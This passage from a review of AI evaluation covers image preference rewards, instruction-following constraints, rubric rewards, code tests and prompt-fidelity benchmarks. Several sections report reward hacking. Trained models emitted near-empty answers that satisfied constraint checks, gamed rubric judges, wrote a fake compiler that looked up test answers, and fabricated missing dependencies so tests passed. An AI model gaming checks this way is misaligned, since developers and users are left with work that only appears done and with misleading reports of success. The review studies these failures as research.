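Deciding when to ask was harder. When the models could choose whether to ask, their scores were much closer to their scores for answering directly. Llama 2's decisions matched human judgments of which questions were ambiguous only 53.7% of the time, compared with 52.1% for random decisions. It was somewhat better at recognising when its direct answer would be correct, at 61.9% accuracy compared with 55.4% for random decisions.

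The image assistant that Pranav M R and colleagues trained in 2026, described earlier, extends this approach to longer conversations, without pairwise comparisons. The researchers also trained a version with impatient simulated users, who were more realistic in that they could stop answering at any time. This didn't make the assistant better at handling impatient users. When tested with them, it recovered 65.9% of the hidden details, while the version trained with patient users recovered 69.1%.

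### People who judge their own pictures

Another way to reduce guesswork is to let the person who wrote the prompt judge the results. *Pick-a-Pic* (Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues, 2023) did this for images with a web app. A user typed a prompt, saw two pictures and picked one or declared a tie. The app then replaced the rejected picture with a new one, and the user could keep choosing or change the prompt. The researchers collected more than 500,000 comparisons and used them to train a reward model called PickScore.

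The researchers also tested how well other people could predict the users' choices. Their friends and colleagues, who saw only the prompt and the pictures, scored 68.0%, while PickScore scored 70.5%. Random guessing scored 56.8% because of how ties were counted. The researchers call PickScore's result superhuman, but with only 500 test examples, the 2.5-point difference could be chance.

More importantly, people predicted one another's choices poorly. Hidden intentions probably explain part of this. Some choices may also have been nearly arbitrary, and the study didn't measure how often users would make the same choice twice.

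ImageReward, another reward model from 2023, learned from outside raters. It scored only 61.1% on the Pick-a-Pic test, though PickScore had the advantage of training on data from the same app. The main image preference datasets differ in who judges and what they judge.

| Preference data | Who judges | Size | What they judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick-a-Pic | The prompt's writer | Over 500,000 comparisons | Personal preference |
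| ImageReward | Outside raters | 137,000 comparisons | Match to text, fidelity and harmlessness |
| HPSv2 | Outside raters | 798,000 choices | Aesthetic appeal, match to text and quality |
| Arena, 2025–26 | The prompt's writer | About 5 million votes | Personal preference |

The sizes for ImageReward and HPSv2 come from *Follow-Your-Preference++* (2026). Arena is a public website where people compare the outputs of competing models.

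HPSv2's successor, HPSv3, selects its data more strictly. *Universal Aesthetic Alignment Narrows Artistic Expression* (Guo, Qian et al., 2025) reports that its raters had to reach 80% agreement with professional artists, and that training used only pairs on which confidence in the raters' agreement exceeded 95%. This removes careless votes, but it also removes pairs on which people have different tastes. The 70/30 bat comparison would presumably have been excluded.

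Both kinds of judge measure intent imperfectly. Outside raters can check a picture against the words but don't know what the writer had in mind. Writers do, but they may pick a beautiful picture that ignores half the prompt. Kirstain and colleagues noticed that PickScore sometimes favoured more attractive pictures "at the cost of faithfulness to the prompt".

Pick-a-Pic also records which anonymous user made each choice, so researchers can model individual tastes instead of averaging them. *Personalize at Test Time* (2026) fits separate rewards for the 631 users with the most comparisons. When a prompt is ambiguous, a user who keeps choosing animals could then get the animal reading even if most users prefer another, but only after making enough choices for the system to learn from.

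### Rewards for beauty

*Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards* (Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett, 2026) tested whether the wording of raters' instructions affects how much they reward beauty. Forty-seven people ranked sets of four faces that were supposedly all AI-generated, although half were real photographs. Some ranked them by "image fidelity/quality" and others by "aesthetic preference".

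To rule out differences in image quality, the researchers compared only the real photographs with one another. Under both instructions, participants tended to give higher ranks to the faces they found more attractive, but the effect was stronger when the instruction mentioned aesthetic preference. Better wording therefore seems to reduce the bias without removing it.

The reward models show a similar pattern. Mannering and colleagues edited single features of faces and measured the correlation between attractiveness and the models' scores. It was 0.64 for PickScore and 0.30 for ImageReward, whose instructions to raters put the least emphasis on personal taste. The instructions may not be the only reason for the difference, since ImageReward's raters also described and scored each picture before ranking it, which could have made them look more carefully.

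This bias can override an explicit request. The researchers asked several older generators for "a photo of an unattractive face" and adjusted the starting noise to raise the HPSv2.1 score. For PixArt-α, predicted attractiveness rose from 0.15 to 0.87 on a scale from 0 to 1. The HPSv2.1 score rose from 0.284 to 0.348, even though the picture now contradicted the prompt. A separate model estimated attractiveness, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the change is too large to dismiss.

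Guo and colleagues found the same conflict beyond faces. They rewrote ordinary captions to request features that raters usually dislike, such as poor lighting or distorted objects. In one example, a picture that followed such a request scored 0.17 on HPSv3, while a conventional picture that ignored it scored 11.56. Edvard Munch's *The Scream* scored 5.23 on HPSv3, while attractive AI-generated images often score between 10 and 15.

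*AutoRubric-T2I* (2026) warns that a generator can raise a single overall score through brightness, contrast or saturation while ignoring what the prompt asked for. A prompt rewriter can also cause this problem before the generator receives the prompt. *POET* (2025) reports that a rewriter trained for aesthetics sometimes led to pictures that matched the prompt less well than those from a general rewriter.

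For many requests, the person wants a more attractive picture. In the study by Kirstain and colleagues, people preferred pictures selected by PickScore over the generator's ordinary output 71.4% of the time. Attractiveness conflicts with what the person wants when they ask for something plain, ugly or unusual, or when training optimizes the reward so heavily that results get worse even for ordinary requests.

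Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*, observed the second problem in two strong current generators, FLUX.2 and Ideogram 4. They trained a reward model on about 5 million Arena votes and used it to train both generators further. An automatic judge then compared pictures from the retrained models with pictures from the originals. A win rate of 50% would mean no improvement.

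| Reward used in training | FLUX.2 | Ideogram 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Arena votes only | 50.7% | 26.6% |
| PickScore only | 46.1% | 33.4% |
| Arena votes plus checks against the prompt | 64.2% | 55.3% |

With preference rewards alone, scores kept rising while the pictures stopped improving and then got worse. FLUX.2 added generic decoration and sometimes left out things specified in the prompt. The votes came from people judging pictures made from their own prompts, so knowing the writer's intent was not enough to prevent this.

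Checking only whether the requested content was present didn't work either, giving FLUX.2 a win rate of 36.6%. Combining the votes with rubric rewards for including requested content and avoiding unrequested additions worked best. The researchers applied the reward for avoiding additions only to prompts that seemed to call for strict adherence. A few extra flowers may be welcome in an Impressionist country road, but probably not in a minimalist image. Applying that reward to every prompt lowered FLUX.2's win rate from 64.2% to 60.5%.

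People also liked the combined approach. After further refinement, FLUX.2 gained 69 points in Arena's blind human comparisons, equivalent to beating the original model about 60% of the time. But Ban and colleagues had removed underspecified one-line prompts from the training set, and they used a language model to expand every test prompt. Their automatic tests therefore provide little evidence of how the generators would handle "a family having breakfast" without that expansion.

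## Automatic checks and rubrics for text and code

A preference comparison gives one verdict on a whole output, whereas verifiable constraints and rubrics let developers score each requirement of a request separately.

### Constraints a program can check

The best-known test of verifiable constraints is Google's IFEval, which Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models*. They used only instructions that a simple program could verify, such as "write 450 to 500 words", and excluded ones like "write with a funny tone". They chose 25 types of instruction, including a ban on commas and "exactly {N} bullet points", and wrote 541 prompts that each contain at least one. To make the prompts, they attached random instructions to basic tasks, used a language model to remove illogical combinations and reword the rest, and then checked every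 prompt by hand.

Even a simple check can reject a response that follows the instruction. If a user wants an email to end with "P.S. I do like the cake" and the model puts that line in bold, the asterisks that mark bold text can prevent a match. IFEval therefore has two scores. The strict score uses the response as written. The loose score also accepts a response that passes after the program removes the asterisks, the first line (often something like "Sure, here it is:"), the last line, or any combination of these. This can produce the opposite error, because removing a line may bring a response that is too long under its word limit. In 2023, GPT-4 followed every instruction in 76.9% of prompts by the strict score and 79.3% by the loose one.

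By 2025, some models with only 2 billion parameters scored above 80% on IFEval. Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025) argue in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* that models had overfitted to its 25 types of constraint. Their test, IFBench, adds 58 new types to 300 requests from real users. One requires two statements for every question. GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored below 50% on IFBench.

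Tests from 2026 combine more requirements and include some that no program can check. *LIFT* (2026) compares several of them.

| Test | Prompts | Requirements per prompt | Basis for grading |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 541 | 1–3 | Program |
| IFBench | 300 | 1–2 | Program |
| AdvancedIF | 1,645 | 6–10 on average | Rubric written by experts |
| ComplexConstraints | 75 public | 10–40 | Rubric written by experts |

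*ComplexIF* (2026) reports that frontier models now score nearly perfectly on IFEval. On ComplexIF's own program-checked tasks, which spread many constraints over several turns of conversation, the best of 14 models met all the constraints less than half the time. A score that requires meeting every constraint falls quickly as constraints are added. A model that meets each of ten independent constraints 93% of the time will meet all ten only 48% of the time.

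Grading by a model adds errors of its own. For the counterintuitive questions in *Inverse IFEval*, Zhang and colleagues began with a judge that was right 88% of the time. They raised this to 98% by picking the best judge for each type of question and rewriting its instructions.

### Training on the checks

Pyatkin and colleagues also used program checks as the reward in training, scoring 16 responses to each prompt by the constraints each response met. They trained on IFEval's constraints and 29 new ones, but held out IFBench's. Training on prompts with up to five or six constraints worked better than training on prompts with fewer, even though IFBench prompts never have more than two.

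The table shows results for Tülu 3, a small open model. AlpacaEval 2 is a general test in which a language model judges the quality of answers.

| Tülu 3 8B | IFEval | IFBench | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 81.1 | 25.5 | 33.5 |
| Trained on checks alone | 92.2 | 44.6 | 21.3 |
| Trained on checks plus a preference reward | 86.1 | 30 | 31.6 |

Training on checks alone greatly improved the model's ability to follow constraints, including ones it had never seen, but made its answers worse overall. One prompt asked what discount would maximise a flower shop's profit and required at least 972 words, certain keywords and some highlighted sections. The trained model responded by repeating the keywords in bold.

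To counter this, Pyatkin and colleagues added a reward model. A response that met at least one constraint gained 1 point if the reward model scored it above 7, and otherwise lost half a point. This recovered most of the lost quality but kept only about a quarter of the gain on IFBench. The researchers call this a good balance, but that seems too favorable.

Other developers have seen the same problem. *From Production Traffic to Post-Training* (2026), a report on building a model for corporate use, describes rewards rising while responses became much shorter and less useful. The benefits can also be narrow. In *MDP-GRPO* (2026), the model improved mostly on format, punctuation and length, and little on constraints that depend on meaning.

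Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, found near-empty answers from frontier models too. In one case, DeepSeek V4 Pro had to include exactly five numbers in an explanation, and its entire answer was "No. 0 1 2 3 4,". IFBench's program gave this full credit, while three model judges gave it an average of 2 out of 10 for quality. Without the constraint, the model's answer scored 9.33. Across the models tested, those that met more constraints tended to give worse answers. Yoon and colleagues note that Artificial Analysis, a widely used evaluation site, measures instruction-following by IFBench's constraint score alone.

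They also trained small models on such checks. For one prompt, the model had to explain a piece of code without using any word more than five times. Before training, it gave a useful three-sentence explanation that met the limit. After training, its whole answer was "config". The checking program gave both answers the same reward.

Bayes' rule shows what the reward leaves out:

log p(y | x, c) = log p(c | y, x) + log p(y | x) + constant

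Here x is the request, c is the constraint and y is the response. The first term on the right, the only one the checks score, measures how well the response meets the constraint. The second measures how plausible the response is as an answer to the request alone.

Rewarding the second term directly also failed. One model learned to repeat predictable phrases, and its average response grew from 485 to 1,677 tokens while its quality score halved. Yoon and colleagues therefore set limits on how plausible a response should be. The lower limit is the plausibility of the original model's answer to the full prompt, and the upper limit is that of its answer to the request without the constraint. A response that meets a constraint earns a small bonus if it falls within these limits. It earns nothing if it exceeds the upper limit, because it is probably repetitive.

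| Average of five small model settings | Constraints met | Quality, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 27.0% | 4.51 |
| Checks alone | 44.9% | 2.96 |
| Checks with plausibility limits | 34.6% | 4.59 |

This method preserved quality but kept less than half of the gain in constraint-following. Some of the rest was probably not worth having, because an answer like "config" counts as a success in the second row.

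### Rubrics and checklists as rewards

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, trained a small model on open-ended questions in medicine and science. A stronger language model read each question with a reference answer and wrote a rubric, usually of seven or eight criteria. It labelled each criterion essential, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid, which the researchers weighted at 1.0, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.9. Another model judged whether a response met each criterion. The reward was

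reward = (sum of the weights of the criteria met) / (sum of all the weights)

One question asks how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient with severe acidosis over the first four hours. The standard formula gives 780 units, but the reference answer recommends starting with about 150, because correcting the acidosis too quickly is risky. The rubric has two essential criteria, three important ones, one optional one and one pitfall, with weights that add up to 5.3. A response could apply the formula and use the patient's data correctly, but recommend all 780 units and meet no other criterion. Because the score is a weighted average, that response would still earn 1.7 of the 5.3, or 0.32, even though its advice could harm the patient.

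The researchers also gave the judge the whole rubric and asked for a single rating from 1 to 10. This worked slightly better overall than adding up the weights. They tested it on 1,000 prompts from HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics written by doctors.

| Source of the reward | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Judge's rating, without a rubric | 23.9% |
| Judge's rating, with a reference answer | 31.7% |
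| Model-written rubric, made without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Model-written rubric, made with a reference answer | 35.9% |
| Human-written rubric | 34.8% |

Rubrics helped, but much of the benefit came from the reference answers. The weights may matter less than they seem to, since a version without the importance labels scored 38.8%, compared with 37.2% for the full rubric. The main experiments used GPT-4o-mini as the grader for both training and the HealthBench results, so the model may partly have learned to score well with that particular grader. That is a weaker explanation for its improvement of up to 7% on a multiple-choice science test.

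*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) applies a similar idea to everyday requests. The researchers collected responses of varying quality to 130,000 instructions and asked a model to list the ways each response could fail. This produced a checklist of yes-or-no questions for each instruction, with each question weighted from 0 to 100. For a request to write a sentence with the word "dense", the checklist asks whether the word appears (weight 100) and whether the sentence is coherent and grammatical (weight 75).

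A model judge scored every item 25 times, and the researchers averaged the scores. If a program could also check the item, they averaged the program's result with the judge's average score. They then used the weighted totals to pick the better of two responses and trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the pairs with DPO.

| Test | Before | Trained with a leading reward model | Trained with checklists |
|---|---|---|---|
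| IFEval, strict | 72.5 | 68.0 | 72.6 |
| InFoBench | 78.1 | 82.0 | 84.1 |
| FollowBench, all constraints met | 71.4 | 69.5 | 75.3 |
| Arena-Hard | 51.3 | 55.1 | 54.6 |
| AlpacaEval | 33.5 | 44.8 | 36.2 |

The title slightly overstates the results. Checklists did better on the first three tests, which measure whether a response meets specific requirements. The reward model did better on the last two, which measure general quality, and was far ahead on AlpacaEval. But the reward model lowered two of the scores, while checklists lowered none.

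In early experiments, the model sometimes wrote an overview of a response instead of the response itself. The researchers stopped this by giving every checklist a maximum-weight requirement that the response address the request directly and suit its context.

### Three bullets for four warnings

Suppose someone asks for three bullet points on a text that contains four safety warnings. Output A has three bullets and leaves out a warning. Output B has four bullets, one for each warning. Output C has three bullets and combines two related warnings in one bullet, such as "Unplug the machine and let it cool before cleaning."

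A format check gives 1 point for exactly three bullets. A rubric gives 1 point for the format and 3 for covering all four warnings. A stricter rule rewards a response only if it meets every requirement, as in *Rufus-Air* (2026), a published training recipe.

| Output | Format check | Rubric | Reward only if everything is met |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: three bullets, one warning missing | 1 | 1 | 0 |
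| B: four bullets, all warnings | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| C: three bullets, two warnings joined | 1 | 4 | 1 |

The format check ranks A above B, and the rubric does the reverse. C ranks first under the rubric and ties with A for first under the format check, so the system can follow the user's words and keep the user safe. It would have to choose between the two if A and B were the only options, if the user also limited each bullet to four words, or if the text had 40 warnings.

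The format check would still be a poor reward for training. It scores A and C equally, so it wouldn't train the model to join two warnings rather than drop one.

The rubric's result depends on scoring coverage as all or nothing. If each warning earned 0.75 points instead, A, which omits a warning, would score 3.25, and B, which has an extra bullet, would score 3. That ranking might be acceptable for a list of picnic ideas, but not for safety warnings.

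### Criteria the user never stated

The prompt in this example doesn't explicitly require the bullets to cover every warning. Whoever writes the rubric has to infer that requirement, so a rubric can contain a guess about intent, just as a rewritten image prompt can.

*RubricBench* (2026) rates how well each criterion reflects what the user wanted, on a scale from 1 to 5. A criterion gets a 5 if the user explicitly requested it or any correct answer must meet it, a 4 if it is a standard but unstated requirement, a 2 if the user probably didn't care about it, and a 1 if it was invented. Covering all four warnings would probably rate a 4 or 5, while making the bullets equally long might rate a 2.

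*Rubricon* (2026) is more cautious. When it looks for gaps in a rubric, it adds a criterion only if it can trace it to something the user wrote. This excludes invented demands, but that step alone might also exclude coverage of the warnings.

Some tests of agents mainly check whether they meet unstated requirements. *Implicit Intelligence* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks for "Do Not Disturb" during a medical appointment. An agent that silences everything follows the literal request, but the user may still need to receive calls from emergency contacts. A rubric that requires this exception would penalise an agent that correctly served someone who wanted complete silence.

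### How models learn to game a rubric

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a small model on medical and science rubrics, using either a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) or a stronger one (GPT-OSS-120B). Three frontier models checked the judges' decisions. At regular intervals, the researchers took the criteria that the training judge had just begun to credit and measured the share that all three frontier models rejected.

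With the weak judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. The stronger judge removed most of the problem, keeping the share between 15% and 28%.

About 36% of the mistaken credits went to responses that met only part of a criterion. A judge making this error might give output A full marks for listing three of the four warnings. Another 35% went to responses that never stated or supported what the criterion required, and the rest went to responses that only roughly matched it. The proportions were similar for both judges.

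A judge that applies the rubric correctly can still reward worse answers. In the medical run with the stronger judge, the frontier models chose the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but chose the original model's answers on 78.4% without it. They rated the trained model's answers as more complete but less accurate, less relevant and much less concise.

The likely reason is that 90.2% of the rubrics' weight rewarded the presence of something, such as a fact or a disclaimer. Only 8.6% depended on a claim being true or on something being absent. In the warnings example, a three-bullet answer that covered all four warnings and added two invented ones would score 4 out of 4. Mahmoud and colleagues caution that their evidence is correlational. The judges without a rubric were also language models, so people might not share those judges' preferences.

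To give models fewer opportunities to game the reward, *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) uses fixed checks where possible and shows the judge only the information needed for each criterion. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives judges known biases to study how models learn to exploit them.

### Code that passes its tests

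A software test runs a program on a chosen input and compares the result with the expected one. It's a literal check on a small part of what the developer wants. If the tests for a sorting program use only three lists, a program that just stores the three expected results will pass without being able to sort.

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measured this problem with 30 large programming tasks, from a small data parser to an operating system kernel. The agents saw a full description of the program and a set of tests for its individual features. Hidden tests used the same features in combination. For a database, the visible tests might cover joining tables and grouping rows separately, while a hidden test required both in one query. The description called for such combinations, so a correct program would pass both sets.

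Every model passed nearly all the visible tests, but many of their programs failed hidden ones. The agent Claude Code, for example, scored 43 to 48 percentage points lower on the hidden tests. The largest gap was 21 points in programs of under 10,000 lines and 100 points in those of over 25,000 lines. One agent wrote a 2,900-line "compiler" that recognised the test inputs and looked up the answers.

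Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap *reward hacking*, or earning a reward without doing the intended job. The fake compiler fits that definition, but a program whose parts work separately and fail together may just have ordinary bugs. The gap is therefore stronger evidence that passing tests can mislead a developer than that agents set out to cheat.

Human reviewers have found similar problems. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) covers SWE-bench Verified, a test built from real problems in open-source projects. According to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*, four maintainers of three of those projects reviewed 296 AI-written changes and would have rejected about half of the ones that passed the tests, often because the code didn't fix the underlying problem. METR doesn't treat the result as a fundamental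 limit on the agents' abilities, because the agents dated from mid-2024 to late 2025 and, unlike human contributors, had no chance to revise their work after feedback.

Tests can also reject good code. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* explains that the tests in open-source projects often check one particular change, so a program that solves the problem another way may fail.

Unclear instructions may make gaming more likely. *EvilGenie* (2025) found far more reward hacking on ambiguous programming problems than on clear ones, though it compared only nine ambiguous problems with 145 clear ones. An explicit rule helps only partly. *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* (2026) studied agents that had to get existing software running. When a component was missing, some agents wrote a substitute, and the tests passed only because of it. Telling the agents not to replace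 missing components made this less common but did not stop it.

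## How images and edits are scored against the prompt

To check whether an image matches its prompt, developers turn the prompt into questions and have a vision model, which takes both images and text, answer them from the image. They use a model because a program can count the words in a letter but can't directly check whether a picture shows a family.

### Turning a prompt into questions

Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *TIFA*, set out the method in five steps:

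1. A language model picks out the elements of the prompt, such as objects, actions, colours and numbers.
2. It writes two questions about each element. The expected answer to the first is "yes", and the expected answer to the second is the element itself.
3. A second language model answers the questions from the prompt alone, and the method drops any question on which the two models disagree.
4. A vision model answers the remaining questions from the picture.
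5. The score is the number of answers that match the expected ones, divided by the number of questions.

For "A wet dog standing on a beach next to the ocean", the first step finds six elements, and the questions include "Is the dog wet?" and "Is the dog wet or dry?" If all 12 questions passed the third step, a picture with a dry dog and everything else right would score 10/12, or 83%. TIFA's scores had a correlation of 0.60 with human ratings, compared with 0.33 for CLIPScore, an older measure that gives a single number for how similar a text and a picture are.

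*Davidsonian Scene Graph* (Cho, Hu and colleagues, 2023) fixed some faults in this approach. A question such as "Is there a blue motorcycle?" combines two facts, so a "no" doesn't show which one is wrong. Vision models also sometimes answered that there was no motorcycle and then that the motorcycle was blue. In the revised method, each question covers one fact, no two questions overlap, and a "no" about the motorcycle cancels the question about its colour. The questions must also cover everything in the prompt and nothing else.

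Because of that last rule, the score measures literal fidelity. For "a family having breakfast", the questions might be whether there is a family, whether they are eating, and whether the food is breakfast food.

| Picture | Family? | Eating? | Breakfast food? | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheerful cartoon, bowl of fruit on the table | Yes | Yes | Yes | 100% |
| Gloomy photograph, family eating doughnuts in silence | Yes | Yes | Yes | 100% |
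| Cheerful cartoon, bowl of fruit, family just sitting down | Yes | No | Yes | 67% |

The teacher with the healthy-eating worksheet would much prefer the third picture to the second, but the third gets the lowest score. The prompt doesn't mention a mood or a purpose, so no question covers them, and choosing the unstated details well doesn't raise the score.

If the language model could add requirements of its own, an image of a family eating rice porridge might lose points for not showing toast. Cho and colleagues therefore count invented questions as errors.

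Even when a prompt states a quality, the score may not reflect it. Cho and colleagues found that people disagreed about whether a picture was "elegant" or "highly detailed". On prompts written by real users, which often contain such words, the vision model gave one generator 91.1%, while human raters gave it 49.4%. Some tests leave out hard cases. Hu and colleagues collected prompts for their benchmark from earlier ones but removed the categories "misspellings", "rare words" and "abstract", so the benchmark barely tests how a generator handles a mistaken prompt.

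### Words that drop out before the check

Kim and colleagues measured how much hard-to-verify wording is left unchecked by FiRe, their model that inspects and corrects its own pictures. They used published ratings of how concrete words are to search the long, detailed prompts of the DPG-Bench test for expressions that are hard to verify by looking at a picture. Of 1,065 prompts, 554 contained at least one.

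| Share of hard-to-verify expressions | First correction | Second correction |
|---|---|---|
| Removed when FiRe summarised the prompt | 92.6% | 91.7% |
| Of the rest, left out when FiRe split the summary into claims | 79.9% | 82.5% |
| Still present in the final claims (calculated) | 1.5% | 1.4% |

These figures describe one method's pipeline, and other methods may keep more. TIFA's first step, for example, extracts adjectives and adverbs along with nouns.

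FiRe was trained to drop this wording. A grading model scored its summaries, and the grader's instructions exclude mood, lighting, weather and time of day from the styles worth checking. They also exclude "cartoon" as too generic to judge reliably, but accept "watercolor" and "pixel art". If the teacher typed "a cheerful cartoon of a family having breakfast", FiRe would probably check neither "cheerful" nor "cartoon".

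The omissions hardly affected FiRe's DPG-Bench results. After two corrections, FiRe scored 84.8 on the prompts with hard-to-verify expressions and 85.2 on the others. This may be because the first pictures already had the right mood, or because few DPG-Bench questions are about mood.

### GenEval and its successors

GenEval, another test from 2023, has 553 short prompts that name common objects, sometimes with a colour, a number or a position. An object detector detects the objects, a second model classifies their colours, and a formula compares their positions, so the scoring doesn't rely on questions about the image.

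*GenEval 2* (Kamath, Chang and colleagues, 2025) found that these automatic checks had become unreliable. The original GenEval agreed with people on 83% of pictures when it came out. Kamath and colleagues collected more than 23,000 human judgments of pictures from eight generators and found that GenEval's disagreement with people had grown as the generators changed.

| Generator, using the original prompts | GenEval's score | Human score |
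|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 44.8% | 42.5% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 69.6% | 77.0% |
| FLUX.1-dev | 62.9% | 73.1% |
| Qwen-Image | 81.4% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 75.4% | 93.1% |

The error is large enough to change rankings. GenEval scores Qwen-Image six points above Gemini, but people rated Gemini slightly higher. Some correct pictures also fail for mechanical reasons. For example, a suitcase under a table may overlap the table too much to satisfy the position formula.

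With rewritten prompts, Gemini's score from human raters rose to 96.7%, which leaves little room for better generators to score higher. *EPIC* (2026) reports a similar problem. GenEval failed 227 of the pictures the paper's method produced, but GPT-5.5 judged that 190 of them met the requirements.

GenEval 2 has 800 prompts and returns to asking a vision model questions. Each prompt contains three to ten "atoms", which are objects, attributes, numbers or relations. "Three pink pigs", for example, has three atoms. The scoring method, Soft-TIFA, records the probability the vision model assigns to each expected answer, then averages the probabilities in two ways. Suppose a picture shows only two pink pigs, and the model assigns 0.95 to pigs, 0.95 to pink and 0.10 to three. The ordinary average is 0.67, which reflects that the picture matches most of the request. The geometric average, the cube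 root of the three numbers multiplied together, is 0.45. It is lower because a single low probability reduces it more than it reduces the ordinary average.

In human scoring, the best generator, Qwen-Image with rewritten prompts, got 85.3% of atoms right but only 35.8% of whole prompts. Most of the drop comes from the number of atoms in each prompt, as with long lists of text constraints. If errors at this rate were independent, about 38% of the prompts would be entirely right.

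GenEval 2 compares the image with the original prompt, even when a language model has rewritten that prompt for the generator. This is sensible because the rewriter could otherwise influence the criteria used to score the image. But the score still ignores most unrequested additions. *Distill the Correction, Not the Rewrite* (2026) therefore adds a separate check, in which a vision model answers four yes-or-no questions about visual styles that the prompt may not have requested.

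Other tests make the requests harder or score more qualities. According to *DraCo* (2025), GenEval++ scores pictures more strictly than GenEval, and ImagineBench pairs objects with unusual attributes. *OneIG-Bench* (2025) also scores style, written text, reasoning and the diversity of a generator's pictures.

### When the right picture depends on an unstated fact

A picture can match every word of a prompt and still be wrong. If someone asks for the Statue of Liberty at 10 p.m. Dubai time, the picture should show daylight, because it is early afternoon in New York. A night scene would pass a test that checks only for the things named in the prompt.

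Commonsense-T2I, from 2024, was an early test of whether generators apply common sense to a prompt. Niu, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *WISE*, extended the idea to 1,000 prompts about culture, time, space and natural science. One asks for Einstein's favourite musical instrument, so the generator has to know that it was the violin. Each prompt comes with an explanation of what the picture should show. A judge model reads the explanation and rates the picture from 0 to 2 for consistency with the prompt, realism and aesthetic quality. The final score is

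WiScore = (0.7 × consistency + 0.2 × realism + 0.1 × aesthetic quality) / 2

A flawless picture of the wrong instrument would therefore score 0.3, which makes low scores on this test worse than they look.

The two kinds of test can give the same picture opposite scores. For a prompt requesting a candle in space, a literal test would check for a candle and a space setting, so a candle burning among the stars would get full marks. WISE gives a normal flame 0 for consistency because a candle needs oxygen to burn. That score is right for a science lesson but harsh on someone who wanted a fantasy picture. As with the Eiffel Tower in Rome, the wording of the prompt doesn't show which kind of picture the user wanted.

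Some of the expected answers are also debatable. One prompt asks for the most representative sport of South Africa, and South Africans might not all choose the same one. Niu and colleagues tried to limit this by filtering out prompts with several equally plausible answers. The filtering makes the scoring fairer, but it leaves WISE testing knowledge of a missing fact and not the judgment that the teacher's breakfast picture needs.

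### How generators rank on the two kinds of test

The table combines literal-test scores listed by Kim and colleagues with results from WISE. For the last column, Niu and colleagues used GPT-4o to replace each indirect prompt with a direct one, such as "Carnation" instead of "The plant often gifted on Mother's Day".

| Generator | GenEval | GenEval++ | DPG-Bench | WISE | WISE, direct prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
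| BAGEL | 0.82 | 0.371 | 85.07 | 0.52 | 0.73 |
| Janus-Pro-7B | 0.80 | 0.246 | 83.78 | 0.35 | 0.71 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 0.74 | – | 84.08 | 0.46 | 0.72 |
| FLUX.1-dev | 0.66 | 0.314 | 83.79 | 0.50 | 0.73 |
| Emu3 | 0.52 | – | 81.60 | 0.39 | 0.63 |

BAGEL comes first or ties for first on every test. Janus-Pro-7B beats FLUX.1-dev by 0.14 on GenEval but loses to it by 0.15 on WISE. With direct prompts, the gap on WISE shrinks to 0.02. This suggests Janus-Pro's main problem on WISE was working out what to draw. Poorer image quality can't explain much of the original gap, because it should have lowered the score for direct prompts too.

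Janus-Pro and FLUX.1-dev score almost the same on DPG-Bench, and FLUX.1-dev is ahead on GenEval++, which is also a literal test, so Janus-Pro is not simply the more literal of the two. Human ratings of FLUX.1-dev were also about ten points higher than its GenEval score, so errors in GenEval may have caused part of the reversal.

Reasoning before drawing can raise scores almost as much as a direct prompt does. BAGEL scored 0.70 on the indirect WISE prompts when it wrote out its thinking first, and 0.73 on direct prompts without thinking. Neither method fixes every failure. In a separate analysis with a different judge, 60.1% of the prompts that had been difficult for generators remained difficult after rewriting. The share was 43.2% for cultural prompts and 85.1% for physics, where knowing the answer may be easier than drawing it. Newer generators score higher on WISE, and DeepGen 1.0, the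 best of the recent ones that Niu and colleagues added, scored 0.73.

*KnowVis* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested more recent commercial systems on prompts that require knowledge. If a prompt is about a convex lens and parallel light rays, for example, the picture has to show the rays converging. In one part of the test, each prompt covers a single point of knowledge, and a picture passes only if it satisfies every required question. Google's Nano Banana 2 did best. Midjourney V7 was strong on aesthetics but weak on knowledge, and scores for general instruction-following didn't fully match knowledge scores either.

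The judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, is a Google model and might have favoured Google's Nano Banana 2, but the top three stayed in the same order when GPT-5.5 was the judge. The researchers work for KlingAI but ranked its Kling Image 3.0 Omni among the weaker systems, so there is no sign that they favoured it. The judge also missed about a fifth of the errors that people found, which is a more practical limitation.

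Supplying the facts helped here too. When Yu and colleagues rewrote the prompts as direct visual instructions, the pass rate rose from 27.1% to 40.8%. For prompts that required recalling an unstated fact, it doubled from 33.3% to 66.7%. They caution that rewriting also changes how hard the instructions are to follow, so the improvement doesn't measure missing knowledge alone.

The other part of KnowVis uses more open-ended prompts, and its optional questions give credit for correct but unrequested content. This comes closer to rewarding a good guess about what to include, but the researchers decide in advance which additions count, based on the knowledge those additions show. An anatomical label in a science diagram might earn credit even if the person who requested the diagram would consider the label clutter.

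### Scoring an edit

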